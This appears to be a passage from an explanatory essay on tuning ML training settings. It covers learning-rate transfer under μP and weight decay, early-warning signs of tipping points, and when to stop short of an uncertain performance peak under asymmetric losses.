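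In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025), Kosson and colleagues questioned the usual explanation for why learning rates transfer under μP. They found that μP's assumptions held only briefly at the start of training. After that, it was mainly weight decay that kept the updates comparable across widths. If so, a developer who follows the μP rules but handles weight decay differently may lose the transfer without knowing why. The safest check is to tune at two or three small sizes and see whether the best setting stays the same or, if it moves, in which direction.

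Most settings elsewhere in this subject have no such theory. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the best number of reasoning steps fell as models grew. Some harms also appear only in larger models, so tests on a small model can't reveal them. For instance, a larger model may complete a proverb that the small one never memorised.

### Warning signs of a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is about to change abruptly. Scheffer and colleagues reviewed them in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009). Near many tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model shows what this does to the data. Let a fraction φ of any disturbance remain after each time step, while new random shocks with variance σ² keep arriving. The variance of the system is then

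σ² / (1 − φ²)

and the correlation between one value and the next is φ. At φ = 0.5, the variance is 1.3σ². At 0.9 it is 5.3σ², and at 0.99 it is 50σ². An observer who sees both the swings and the correlation growing has some reason to expect a tipping point.

A smooth peak needn't produce either sign. Suppose a system settles at the outcome 10√x − x, and half of any disturbance remains after each step, whatever the value of x. Its variance and correlation are the same at x = 16, 25 and 36, because the system is equally stable before, at and after the peak. The effect of a little more input falls to zero at x = 25, but the speed of recovery stays the same. To detect that zero effect, someone has to change the input slightly and measure the response.

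The warning signs can be useful when the harm comes from a loss of stability. In the earlier example of gradient descent with a single weight, the swings die out more slowly as the learning rate approaches its limit. But the best learning rate is half that limit, so the warning comes well after the peak.

### When to stop short

Suppose raising a setting adds 1 point per unit up to a peak and takes away 4 points per unit beyond it. The developer thinks the peak is equally likely to be at 8, 10 or 12. Stopping at 8 is better on average than stopping at 10, the average of the three estimates. A setting of 8 scores 8 in every case, while a setting of 10 scores 0 if the peak is at 8 and 10 otherwise, for an average of 6.7.

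More input gains 1 per unit if the peak is still ahead and loses 4 per unit if it has passed, so the developer should stop when the probability of having passed the peak reaches 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the uncertainty about the peak follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the stopping point is 8.3. It would be 10 if the fall were as steep as the rise.

This assumes a single choice. If the system instead runs for 50 weeks and is scored each week, and the developer can change the setting after the first week, trying 10 is better. In one case out of three, the system scores 0 in the first week and 8 in each of the other 49. In the other two cases, it scores 10 in all 50 weeks. The average total is 464, compared with 400 for staying at 8. If the first choice is permanent, for example because the developer has overwritten the only copy of a model or published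 its weights, the average total for trying 10 is 333, and 8 is again the better choice.
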